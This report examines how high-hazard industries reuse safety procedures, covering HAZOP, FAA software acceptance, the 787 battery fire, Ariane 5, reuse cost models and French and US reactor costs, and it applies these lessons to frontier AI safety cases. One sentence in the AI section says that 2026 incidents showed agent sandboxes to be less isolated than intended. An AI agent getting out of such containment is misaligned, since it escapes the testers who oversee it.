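# Reusing safety procedures in high-hazard industries, and how far the practice carries over to AI

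## What counts as a reusable safety procedure

Aviation, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing are high-hazard industries because a single failure can kill many people, including people who had no part in the work. Companies in these industries rarely invent all their own safety measures. They follow written standards, install equipment that a regulator has already approved, study one another's accidents and open their sites to outside inspectors. A safety procedure is a repeatable way of finding, preventing, containing or responding to a hazard, with instructions that others can follow.

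Reusable safety procedures are expensive to develop, and many exist only because something went badly wrong. If one organisation has paid to learn how to handle a hazard, how much does the next one save by reusing its procedure? And does the answer hold for artificial intelligence, where companies are now trying to develop safety procedures?

Reusing a procedure never saves the whole of its original cost. A new user has to pay to fit the procedure to its own system, which is the adaptation cost. The user also has to pay for revalidation, which means checking again that the procedure or component works under the new conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, addressed both in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which set out how companies could share approved software. The FAA says that the first user will probably spend more than usual and later users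 probably less, but that acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

### Five things that organisations reuse

An organisation may reuse a method, a requirement, a component, a body of evidence or a whole institution from another organisation. How much it saves depends partly on which of these it reuses.

A method is a way of searching for hazards. Chemical engineers use one called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts, writes down what each part should do, and then applies a short list of guide words to each description, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". When the team applies "more" to the pressure in a reactor vessel, it has to work out what could raise the pressure, what would happen then and what would stop it. The international standard for the technique, the IEC's *Hazard and operability studies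 (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes worked examples from well outside chemistry, including a procedure for sounding horns in a railway yard. A team that borrows HAZOP doesn't have to devise a method, but it still has to do all of the searching itself.

A requirement gives an answer in advance. For one type of railway tank car, the US regulation in FindLaw's *§ 49.179.220–6 Thickness of plates* requires the wall of the outer shell to be at least seven-sixteenths of an inch thick, about 11 millimetres. A builder can follow that figure and an inspector can check it with a gauge, but neither can tell from the figure alone what loads or accidents the people who chose it considered, which matters once the design of the car changes.

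With a component, the user buys a finished product. The simplest example is a certified valve, but software can work the same way. Under FAA guidance, one company can get an operating system accepted as part of an aircraft project, and another company can then install it without a further FAA review of its data. The software must be unchanged, the new project must raise no safety concern, and the installation must stay within the limits in the FAA's acceptance letter. Those limits are the conditions of use, the bounds within which an approval or a piece of safety evidence holds. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that manufacturers had reused software for years before this guidance, but informally, settling each case with whichever FAA office handled the project.

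Plants can share safety evidence without sharing hardware. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, accepts "topical reports" on subjects such as an analytical model or the performance tests of a component. NRC staff review each report once, and many plants may then cite it. According to the NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports*, each plant must still show that its own case falls within the limits stated in the report, and the staff verify this every time.

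The largest thing to reuse is an institution, a standing arrangement for inspecting, reporting or approving. The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect its own plants and share information, so that no operator has to build an inspection regime alone. Standards bodies are another kind of institution. They write and revise agreed requirements or methods, and some also enforce them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the HAZOP standard, does not enforce its standards. They are recommendations, and independent bodies handle certification.

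### Reuse across organisations and across generations

Reuse across organisations means that one company or site adopts a procedure, component or body of evidence that another developed. Reuse across generations means applying a procedure or body of evidence made for one version of a technology to its successor. The two are easy to confuse because a rule that a whole industry has followed for decades seems likely to keep working. Aircraft batteries show how a procedure can be reusable in one of these senses but not the other.

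The US rules for batteries on large airliners date from February 1965, when regulators carried them over from an older code with little rewording. They applied to every manufacturer of such aircraft, so reuse across organisations was about as complete as possible. Nickel-cadmium batteries then became common in small aircraft, and fires and failures followed. In 1977 and 1978 the FAA added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries on large aircraft too.

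The next change came with Boeing's 787, which used large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explains why the agency found its existing rules inadequate. Lithium-ion cells are more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. Overcharging them can form unstable metallic lithium, which may ignite. Some also contain a flammable liquid electrolyte. Lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries do not, so the FAA had never applied its fire-protection rule for flammable fluids to airliner batteries. It applied that rule to the 787's lithium-ion batteries as one of nine conditions that replaced the 1965 provisions for them. The 1965 provisions stayed in force for the aircraft's other batteries.

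A rule that had worked for every manufacturer needed fixing twice when battery chemistry changed. The fix transferred between companies quite easily, since the FAA had adopted similar conditions for the Airbus A380 in December 2006, less than a year earlier.

The new conditions did not prevent a fire. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery burned in a parked 787 after the passengers and crew had left. In *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the fire to a short circuit inside one cell and to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature, that spread to neighboring cells. The 2007 conditions had already required a design that ruled out such rises, but the evidence that the battery met them was weak. According to AINonline's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Boeing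 had considered whether runaway could spread from cell to cell and dismissed the possibility without supplying the analysis, so neither its engineers nor the FAA's examined the matter fully. When a requirement is updated for a new generation of technology, someone still has to show that the new design meets it.

Reuse can also fail between generations of a single programme. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in June 1996. It carried the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and orientation, from its predecessor, Ariane 4. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that nobody had tested the system for the new launch environment. On Ariane 5, the system had a different operational profile, meaning the range and frequency of situations it meets in use. The inquiry findings in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) single out a software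 function that was useful only before lift-off but kept running afterwards, and that the engineers had left out of their simulations.

Ariane 5 had two of these units, and they failed at the same time because both ran the same faulty software. When one flaw defeats several barriers, or several organisations, at once, it is called a common-cause failure. Any kind of reuse carries this risk, because a flaw in a shared part is present everywhere the part is used.

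Some procedures survive a change of technology. The boiler and pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets rules for vessels that hold steam or gas under pressure. According to ASME's *BPVC X* (2015), builders of nuclear plants at first applied codes that ASME had written for fossil-fuel plants, and the code later gained a nuclear section. ASME is describing its own product, but in its account the industry started from the old rules and then added to them.

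### The three industries

In aviation, the hazard is a crash that kills everyone aboard and sometimes people on the ground. Airlines operate the aircraft, and a small number of manufacturers build the large ones. National authorities such as the FAA and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority regulate both. Above all, the industry standardises the design. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a model of aircraft, and then builds many copies of that model. Because those copies fly all over the world, regulators depend on one another. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) quotes the Civil Aviation Authority's view that countries come to respect each other's oversight through trust and common international standards.

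Nuclear power has far fewer units. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) reports more than 400 reactors in operation and over 60 under construction. The hazard is a release of radioactive material, which can displace whole populations even when it kills nobody. It can also turn the public against reactors in other countries, which is why the industry says that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. Utilities usually run the plants, and a national regulator licenses them. In the United States, the NRC reviews every application in detail. Operators share training, accreditation and methods of analysis, but reactor designs have varied a good deal from site to site. *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) argues that US licensing still suits the custom-built, water-cooled reactors of the 1950s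 to 1970s. The Alliance campaigns for advanced reactors and so has an interest in this claim, but the claim is about reusing licensing procedures across generations of reactors.

Chemical plants are the most varied of the three. Their main hazards are fire, explosion and the escape of toxic gas, and their operators range from multinational companies to small firms with one site. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration oversees the danger to workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversees the danger to people and land outside the site. Two plants may have almost no chemistry in common, so a standard design would be of little use to most of them. They can share rules for common equipment, such as the ASME code, which was written after a series of boiler explosions in Massachusetts, including one that killed 58 people at a Brockton shoe factory in 1905.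 They can also share methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* traces the method from its first publication in 1974, through guides from the British company ICI and the Chemical Industries Association, to an international standard in 2001.

### How developers build and release an AI model

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their products are foundation models, which the Ada Lovelace Institute defines as single models capable of a wide range of tasks. GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, was an early example.

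Training begins with a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an enormous collection of text and other data. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction slightly. After a vast number of these steps, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. The developer chooses the data and goals of training but has to test the finished model to discover much of what it can do, whereas an aircraft designer specifies what a part must do before anyone makes it.

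A test of that sort is a capability evaluation. The tester might ask a model to break into a series of computer networks, and record how many it breaks into and how much help it gets. Developers often use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Testers therefore place them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions away from real systems. The sandbox is a form of containment, meaning any barrier that keeps a hazardous material, process or AI agent from affecting the outside world. A reactor's containment building is another example. Several incidents with AI agents in 2026 showed that sandboxes are not always as isolated as their builders suppose.

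The developer then adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that screens questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, or restrict the strongest capabilities to selected customers. Developers usually keep a released model on servers they control and let people use it over the internet, so they can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the model's "weights", the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies. In either case, a successor usually follows within months, and its abilities need to be tested again.

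AI has had weaker outside checks than the older industries. In nuclear power and aviation, government agencies set the acceptable level of risk, companies must show that they meet it, and inspectors return repeatedly. Özcan compared these arrangements with AI in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* and found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves under mostly voluntary commitments.

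The safety case, a tool from the older industries, has already drawn interest in the AI field. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a nuclear plant, it includes a classification of components by their importance to safety and an extended analysis of the design against the regulator's requirements. For an AI model, the central claim might be that public release will not give criminals significant help in breaking into computer networks. The developer could support the claim with capability evaluations in which the model failed at such tasks, or with tests in which its safeguards held. Either way, the argument covers one model with one set of safeguards and one form of access, and those are its conditions of use. Verma and Williams note that the UK's AI Safety Institute has discussed safety cases for frontier AI. They cite two attempts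 to write safety cases for AI in established safety-critical industries, both for hypothetical systems.

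## How the cost of a procedure changes with the number of users

The saving from reuse depends on how many organisations share the original expense. Suppose that developing a shared procedure costs S, which covers the research, the trials, the writing and any approval that later users can rely on. Each of n users then pays an adaptation cost, a, and spends v on revalidation. The average cost per user is:

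S/n + a + v

As more users join, S/n shrinks towards zero but a and v do not change. The average therefore falls towards a + v but never below it.

Now let B be the cost of a bespoke procedure, one that an organisation makes from scratch for itself. Reuse pays when the average is below B, which happens when:

n > S/(B − a − v)

The denominator is what each user saves by adopting the shared procedure instead of building one, before counting the cost of developing the shared procedure. If adapting and checking it costs as much as building a new one, the saving is zero and sharing never pays off, however many users there are.

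In a hypothetical case where S = 10, B = 2, a = 0.3 and v = 0.2 (in millions of dollars), each adopter saves $1.5 million, so break-even comes at 6.7 users, or 7 in practice.

| Users | Average cost of the shared procedure ($m) | Compared with a bespoke one ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 8.5 more |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 more |
| 7 | 1.93 | 0.07 less |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 less |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.4 less |

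Increasing the number of users from 4 to 20 lowers the average cost by 2 million, while increasing it from 20 to 100 lowers it by only another 0.4 million. Beyond that point, an industry gains more by making the procedure easier to adapt and check than by recruiting more users.

### Changed conditions and short shelf lives

So far the formula treats the original work as valid for everyone who adopts the procedure. Often some of it isn't, as the FAA found when Boeing put lithium-ion batteries into the 787. Let q be the share of the bespoke work that a user has to redo because the old result does not hold in its case. The average becomes:

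S/n + a + v + qB

With 20 users, the cost per user is 1.0 + 2q, where q is the share of the work that has to be redone, so the saving disappears when q reaches 0.5. A larger group can redo more of the work before losing the saving. With 7 users, the limit is only 4%. Even with unlimited users it is 75%, because adapting and checking the procedure already take up a quarter of the bespoke cost.

A new generation of the technology can also make a procedure obsolete. The industry then has to spend S again, and only the users within that generation share the cost. With 4 developers, the average cost is 3.0 million, 50% more than a bespoke procedure, so together they would pay 12 million instead of 8 million.

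The average cost per use depends on how many times organisations use the procedure before it expires, so keeping it for more generations lowers the average just as adding companies does. If the same 4 developers could keep the procedure for two generations, adapting and checking it each time, they would spread S over eight uses and the average would fall to 1.75 million. Five generations would bring it down to 1.0 million, the same as 20 companies in a single generation. If the procedure needs partial renewal at each new generation, 4 developers still save money in the long run as long as the renewal costs less than 60% of S. An industry with few companies and rapid model releases, such as frontier AI, therefore depends heavily on procedures that remain usable from one generation to the next.

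### What software engineers have measured

Software engineers have tried to estimate each part of this formula. Frakes and Terry surveyed the published models in *Software Reuse* (1996). One, by Gaffney and Durek, is essentially the formula above with every cost expressed as a multiple of B. It needs two ratios, one for how much more it costs to write a component that others can reuse and one for how much it costs to fit that component into a new product.

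Frakes and Terry report that Poulin and colleagues, whose metrics IBM used, estimated that reusable code costs 1.5 times as much to write as single-use code. Another team studied the FAA's Advanced Automation System, a large software project, and found that the multiple was often two. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes a widely known method for estimating software costs, gives lower multiples. Calibrated on 161 projects, they range from 1.07 for reuse within one organisation's programme to 1.24 for reuse across several product lines.

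The gap is smaller than it looks, because under the manual widely reusable code should also meet higher standards of reliability and documentation, each with its own multiplier. For a component that would otherwise have ordinary ratings, the multipliers for reuse, reliability and documentation together come to about 1.7. Code whose failure could kill someone would need the top reliability rating anyway, so the multiplier for making it reusable is closer to 1.4.

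These ratios favour reuse much more than the invented case does, where S is five times B. At 1.5 to 2 times, S would be 3 million to 4 million and sharing would save money from the third user. But more complex components need more uses to recover their cost. In a study by Favaro that Frakes and Terry describe, simple components needed two uses, a more complex one about five, and the most complex thirteen. A safety procedure meant for many different sites is probably closer to the complex components.

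The cost of each later use varies even more, depending on how much of the original work comes with the component. Poulin and colleagues put it at 20% of the cost of new code. Gaffney and Durek estimated 85% if the new user receives only the source code and has to repeat the requirements, design and testing, but 8% if the requirements and design are included and only testing remains. If writing code for reuse costs 1.5 times as much as writing new code, break-even comes at ten uses with the 85% figure and two with the 8% figure. A safety rule that reaches its users without the reasoning behind it, such as a bare figure for the thickness of a tank car's shell, is much like code without its design.

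Frakes and Terry warn that nobody had derived the cost-benefit models in their survey from data or validated them with data. The COCOMO II manual's account of reuse has somewhat firmer support, from an analysis of nearly three thousand reused modules at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. Even an unchanged module there cost about 5% as much as a new one, because somebody had to find it, assess it and absorb it.

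Once a programmer changes anything, the cost climbs steeply. The programmer has to understand the code first and then recheck its connections to everything else. If a system has m modules and a programmer changes k of them, the number of connections to recheck is:

k(m − k) + k(k − 1)/2

The first term counts links between a changed module and an unchanged one, and the second counts links between two changed modules. Changing 2 modules out of 10 means rechecking 17 of the 45 connections, or 38%. So q can rise much faster than the share of the procedure that a user alters. If altering a fifth of a safety procedure meant repeating 38% of the work, the average cost for 20 users in the invented case would be 1.76 million, compared with 1.4 million if only a fifth of the work had to be repeated. By the manual's formula, adapting a badly written and unfamiliar module takes more effort than writing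 a new one once about half of it needs changing, and at worst takes twice as much. The FAA's condition that reusable aircraft software stay unchanged therefore makes economic sense as well as protecting safety.

More recent evidence points the same way, though the results vary widely. Krüger and Berger (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, interviewed engineers at Axis, a maker of network cameras, and reviewed 57 publications. Building features for reuse cost a median of about 20% extra across five studies, and each new product built on a shared platform cost about 67% less across nine. The 67% has no single baseline, because some of those nine studies compared the platform with building a standalone product and others with copying an earlier one.

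Copying an existing product and then maintaining the copy separately also saves money at first, 35% according to one report in Krüger and Berger's review. But the copies diverge, and an engineer at Axis said that a copy merged back after a year and a half might no longer work. Companies that each rewrite a common safety procedure may have similar trouble when someone later corrects the original. A shared platform doesn't entirely solve this, since the review also found cases where passing on changes cost more within a platform than between copies.

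Certification makes every later use of safety-critical software more expensive. DDC-I's *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) puts the cost of developing one component to the highest aviation assurance level at tens of millions of dollars, and estimates that modular design can cut recertification costs on derivative systems by 50% to 70%. This is a vendor's claim, as DDC-I sells an aircraft operating system on that basis. Even if the estimate is right, recertification still costs 30% to 50% of what it would without modular design. Modular design helps because it can confine a change to one part of the safety argument, whereas a small change can reopen the whole argument if it treats the system as one piece.

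### Getting cheaper with practice

None of this requires anyone to get better at the work. Twenty companies that split a bill each pay a twentieth of it even if they learn nothing. Learning is a separate source of savings, and the standard description of it comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building aircraft falls in a regular way as the number built rises. The usual form of the learning curve is:

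C(n) = C(1) n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units built so far, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), called the progress ratio. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports that this ratio is regularly about 80% for fighters, bombers and transport planes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first aircraft costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51, so each further 20% reduction takes twice as many additional aircraft as the one before.

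Writers do not always mean the same thing by C(n). According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. On that reading, 64 is the average for the first four aircraft, and the fourth costs about 45. Anyone borrowing a progress ratio from another industry needs to know whether it applies to the average cost so far or to the cost of the latest unit.

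The ratio also varies with the work. Hirschmann found steeper curves where people set the pace than where machines did, and three-quarters of the direct labour in building airframes was assembly. This is mildly encouraging for safety procedures, because people do most of the work in a hazard study or an inspection, though both are very different from airframe assembly. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which the vast majority of cost reductions per doubling lay between 5% and 40%. It adds that many technologies show no such decline, and that b is about zero for most minerals and fossil fuels. The rate for reactor construction therefore can't be inferred from other technologies.

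It is also hard to tell whether experience causes the fall in cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have often read the learning curve as causal and subsidised production to lower an industry's costs. But suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g while costs fall exponentially at a rate m for an unrelated reason, such as better materials. Plotting cost against output then gives a perfect learning curve with b = m/g, even though nobody learned anything by building. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative production tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential path, so a learning curve and a plain time trend give similar forecasts. A falling cost is therefore weak evidence that repetition caused the fall.

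Where learning by doing occurs, it benefits the team that does the work. The COCOMO II multipliers from the USC Center for Software Engineering imply that a team with six years' experience of an application needs about two-thirds of the effort of a team with two months or less. They also imply that high staff turnover increases effort, as one would expect if much of the knowledge leaves with the people. For one organisation to learn from another, the other has to record what it found, and the first has to receive the record, believe it and act on it.

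Suppose that, in the invented case, the cost of adapting and checking starts at 0.5 million and follows an 80% curve. Twenty companies that each do the work once, without sharing what they learn, would each pay the full 0.5 million. If each passed on everything it learned, the twentieth would pay about 0.19 million. All twenty would share the development cost S in either case, so sharing that cost would not by itself produce this second saving. Companies can pursue it by pooling their experience through a body such as INPO.

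### Why companies wait for someone else to pay

In the invented case, sharing a procedure among 20 users saves the group 20 million, but no single company has a commercial reason to develop it. A company that develops the procedure and gives it away spends 10.5 million, when a bespoke version would have cost it 2 million. The other nineteen pay 0.5 million each. Some of them may be direct competitors, in which case the developer has also lowered its rivals' costs. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Each company does best if another goes first, but if they all wait, each ends up building its own procedure.

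Charging for the procedure can solve the problem. If each of the other companies paid about 0.45 million, the developer's net cost would equal the cost of a bespoke procedure, and the others would still gain at any price below 1.5 million. Charging works for a product that the seller can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay, such as an aircraft operating system, but it works badly for a method that a rival can copy from a conference talk. In that case, companies may need to split the cost in advance through an industry body, or a government may have to pay for the work or require it.

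The incentive to free-ride is weaker when the extra cost is small. A company that needs the procedure must pay the bespoke cost anyway, and at Poulin's ratio it would spend only another 1 million to make the result reusable. It may also care what happens at its competitors' sites, as nuclear operators do. In the invented case, a company would pay all of S itself if it valued its rivals' added safety at more than 8.5 million.

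### Cheap procedures and cheap safety

All these figures measure what a procedure costs, and a procedure can get cheaper without becoming a more cost-effective way to reduce risk. Suppose each of the 20 companies faces an expected loss of 10 million from some hazard. A bespoke procedure costs 2 million and prevents 80% of the loss, or 0.25 million per million of loss avoided. The shared procedure costs half as much but prevents only 30% of the loss, because it fits each site less closely. It therefore costs more per million of loss avoided, at 0.33 million.

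However, a procedure that many organisations have used may have fewer mistakes left in it. One study in Frakes and Terry's survey found that 98% of the software modules that programmers reused unchanged were free of faults, but those modules also tended to be small and simple, which would have made them reliable anyway. A component that was free of faults in its old setting can also be wrong for a new one, as Ariane 5's guidance software was.

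Popularity is also weak evidence that a procedure is better than the alternatives. Way and colleagues describe economic models in which a worse technology takes an early lead by chance and keeps it, because accumulated experience makes it cheaper for each new customer. A safety procedure could become entrenched in the same way. Its users would then share a risk of common-cause failure, which the average cost per user does not include.

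A company also has a financial incentive to skip the check. In the 20-user case, leaving out v would cut its cost from 1.0 million to 0.8 million. It would then look like the most efficient user of the procedure, but it would be the only one that didn't know whether the procedure worked at its site.

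## What building and running nuclear plants shows about repetition and cost

Nuclear power is a good test of whether repetition makes a hazardous technology cheaper, because companies have built hundreds of large reactors, many of them to a repeated design, and researchers can compare what they cost. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) estimates that construction makes up 60% to 80% of the lifetime cost of nuclear electricity.

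American utilities bought reactors from several manufacturers, hired various engineering firms and often customised the size and design. In France, one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered all 58 reactors of the main programme in six series, each with its own standard design. EDF also managed their construction and then ran them. Standardisation would therefore have been most likely to lower costs in France.

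### France's standard reactors

French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the country's programme went on, according to its first detailed cost history, which Arnulf Grubler published in 2009 and 2010. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) explains his method. No official source gave a cost for each reactor, so he used a computer model to find the costs that best fitted total construction spending in each year, the dates of work on each reactor and a typical pattern of spending over a project. He estimated that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, rose about 2.5 times over the first five series of reactors and nearly three times once the sixth was included. He called this "negative learning", because costs rose as experience grew.

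In 2012 France's national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published the actual construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared these costs with Grubler's estimates. The estimates were fairly accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. On the audited figures, costs rose by an average of 3.8% a year instead of 9%, and the last pair cost 1.5 times as much per megawatt as the first.

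The table sets the average cost per unit of capacity in each series against that of the first series, CP0.

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Grubler's estimate | Audited cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 2.2–2.7 | 1.7 |

The two accounts differ mainly over the last 16 reactors. Even the audited increase depends on which later pair one compares with the first. The final pair, at Civaux, cost 1.5 times as much as the first, but the pair at Chooz, finished two years earlier, cost almost twice as much.

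The audited costs of individual pairs show that the first pair was the most expensive in each of the last three series. Later pairs cost on average 22% less than the first in the P4 series, 12% less in P'4 and 23% less in N4. But each new design raised the cost again, and the first N4 pair cost about a third more than the average P'4 pair. The 900-megawatt reactors don't follow this pattern (the first CP0 pair was the cheapest of its series), so the evidence is suggestive at best.

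Escobar Rangel and Lévêque looked for the same effect statistically. An ordinary regression on the 29 pairs found no significant effect of experience, because French reactors became both larger and slower to build over time. They then used a method that combines variables that move together into a few underlying trends. With this method, each extra reactor completed in France was associated with a 1.2% higher cost for a later one, less 0.5% if the two were in the same size class and a further 0.6% if they were of the same type. A reactor of the same type counts in all three ways, so the effects almost cancel out. Repetition seems to have held costs roughly steady while the programme as a whole became more expensive, though the method can't fully separate the effects of size, date and building time.

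Koomey, Hultman and Grubler argue in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the audited French total of €73 billion leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which would bring it to €83 billion. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who obtained extra data from EDF to cover engineering costs, put the cost per kilowatt at €920 for one pair of reactors at Tricastin and €2,200 at Chooz, 2.4 times as much. All these accounts show that French costs rose, but the size of the increase remains in dispute.

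### Who learned from whom

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined the French data with American data to get 128 observations, counting each pair of French reactors as one. They estimated cost and construction time together because each affects the other. A utility may pay more to finish sooner, and a delay adds to the cost by keeping workers and equipment on site longer. To help isolate the effect of construction time on cost, they used expected growth in electricity demand, which affects how urgently a utility wants a plant.

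They then divided earlier experience into four kinds, according to whether the earlier reactor was the same model and whether it had the same architect-engineer, the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the contractors. Only experience with the same model and the same firm reduced costs. A 1% increase in that experience lowered the cost by 0.124%. They describe this as a saving of 12.4% on the second unit, but that figure is just the effect of a 1% increase multiplied by 100. The standard learning-curve formula, with b set at 0.124, gives a saving of about 8% for each doubling, compared with the 20% that Hirschmann reported for aircraft.

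A firm made no detectable saving when other firms had built the earlier reactors of the same model. The margin of error allows for a direct saving of only about 2% with each doubling of the other firms' experience. A firm's own experience with other models did not lower its costs either, and was associated with longer construction times. Reuse across organisations and across generations of reactors therefore did not make plants cheaper to build here. The American firms were separate companies with no obvious reason to teach one another, so the result may only show what happens when nobody organises the sharing.

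This helps to explain why France and the United States fared so differently. In a wider set of reactors from the same study, the average French reactor came after nine others of the same model by the same builder, while the average American reactor came after two. American costs rose from about €600 per kilowatt at Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989.

Standard designs also helped in a way that didn't depend on learning. Reactors took longer to finish in countries that were building many different models at once. By the study's estimate, reducing the variety of American reactors to the French level would have cut construction times by about a sixth, and each 1% cut in construction time lowered costs by about 1.9%. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that variety strains suppliers and gives the safety regulator more designs to assess. They found a similar effect on construction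 times in a sample that also included Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

Innovation, by contrast, raised costs. The study measured innovation by each country's stock of nuclear patents, giving older patents less weight, and found that a 1% larger stock was associated with a cost about 1.4% higher. It attributes this to the fact that much nuclear innovation is aimed at safety, which makes reactors safer but more complicated. However, patents mostly record small improvements, so the result doesn't show whether a radically different reactor would be cheaper.

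### Is rising cost built into the technology?

Grubler thinks that building more reactors may raise the cost of the next one, even in a country as well organised as France. He draws on an older hypothesis that experience makes reactors more complex, as operators discover unexpected problems and designers respond to them.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) tested this on a broader sample of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their best example is South Korea, where costs fell continuously. A summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of the three worked, points out that South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors and that a single utility designs,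 builds, owns and operates its plants. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that experience lowered costs under those conditions.

Koomey and colleagues, who were partly defending their own earlier studies, replied that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. They argued that costs had risen since the 1970s in every other country in the sample, and that the early declines in the United States came from demonstration plants and other reactors too small or unusual to be much of a guide to modern ones. They also complained that the data were not public. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but publishing them is not the same as having them audited.

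The two sides also disagree about which costs to count. Lovering and her co-authors used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, as though the plant had been built in a single night. Koomey and colleagues think this hides much of the problem, because plants that take longer to build also cost more to finance. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure any trend in the cost of construction itself.

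Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is the better measure of whether builders learn, though an investor has to pay the interest too. South Korea may be a well-documented exception to rising costs. One such exception would be enough to show that rising costs are not inevitable, but not that they are unusual. Both sides accept that no single learning rate applies to reactors everywhere.

The American record is the least encouraging. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of rising costs in 50 years of US construction data. According to MIT News, their most surprising result was that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first. They attributed the gap between expected and actual costs to designs that were poorly suited to differences between sites and changes over time.

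This is consistent with the 8% saving, because Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated what repetition saves when everything else stays the same. In the United States, later copies of a design were built under newer rules, and often by a different company. Those changes could easily have cancelled out a small saving from repetition.

### Rules, size and management

Tighter safety rules account for part of the American increase. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a rise in the number of US safety guidelines from 3 in 1970 to 143 by 1978. This rise came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted, although they present it as a consequence of the accident. They estimate that the accident lengthened American construction times by about 31% and had no detectable effect in France. Koomey and colleagues add that 40% of US project cancellations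 came before the accident.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for rising costs in France, where the rules were stable. Grubler accepts that the later French designs were safer in some respects but doubts that safety drove the changes. EDF wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. In his view, the worst case was the N4, an entirely French design for which builders could not use what they had learned from the earlier reactors, which used an American design under licence.

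Studies disagree about whether larger reactors cost more per megawatt. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, found that a 1% increase in capacity goes with a 1.31% increase in cost, so larger plants cost more per megawatt. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per megawatt, even after allowing for its longer construction time. The French reactors come in only three sizes, and each increase in size brought a new design. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's combined sample is more varied, which makes it the better guide to the effect of size alone. If so, part of the apparent cost of larger reactors in France came from changing the design.

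Management also affects cost. In the combined sample, plants cost roughly 23% less when the utility acted as its own architect-engineer. A utility that hires another firm to run the project may know less about the true costs than the firm does, and Grubler notes that American contracts often reimbursed the firm's costs and added a fee. EDF always managed its own construction, so some of the French advantage came from having one competent owner in charge. A country that copied only the standard designs would not gain that part of the advantage.

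### Running the plants

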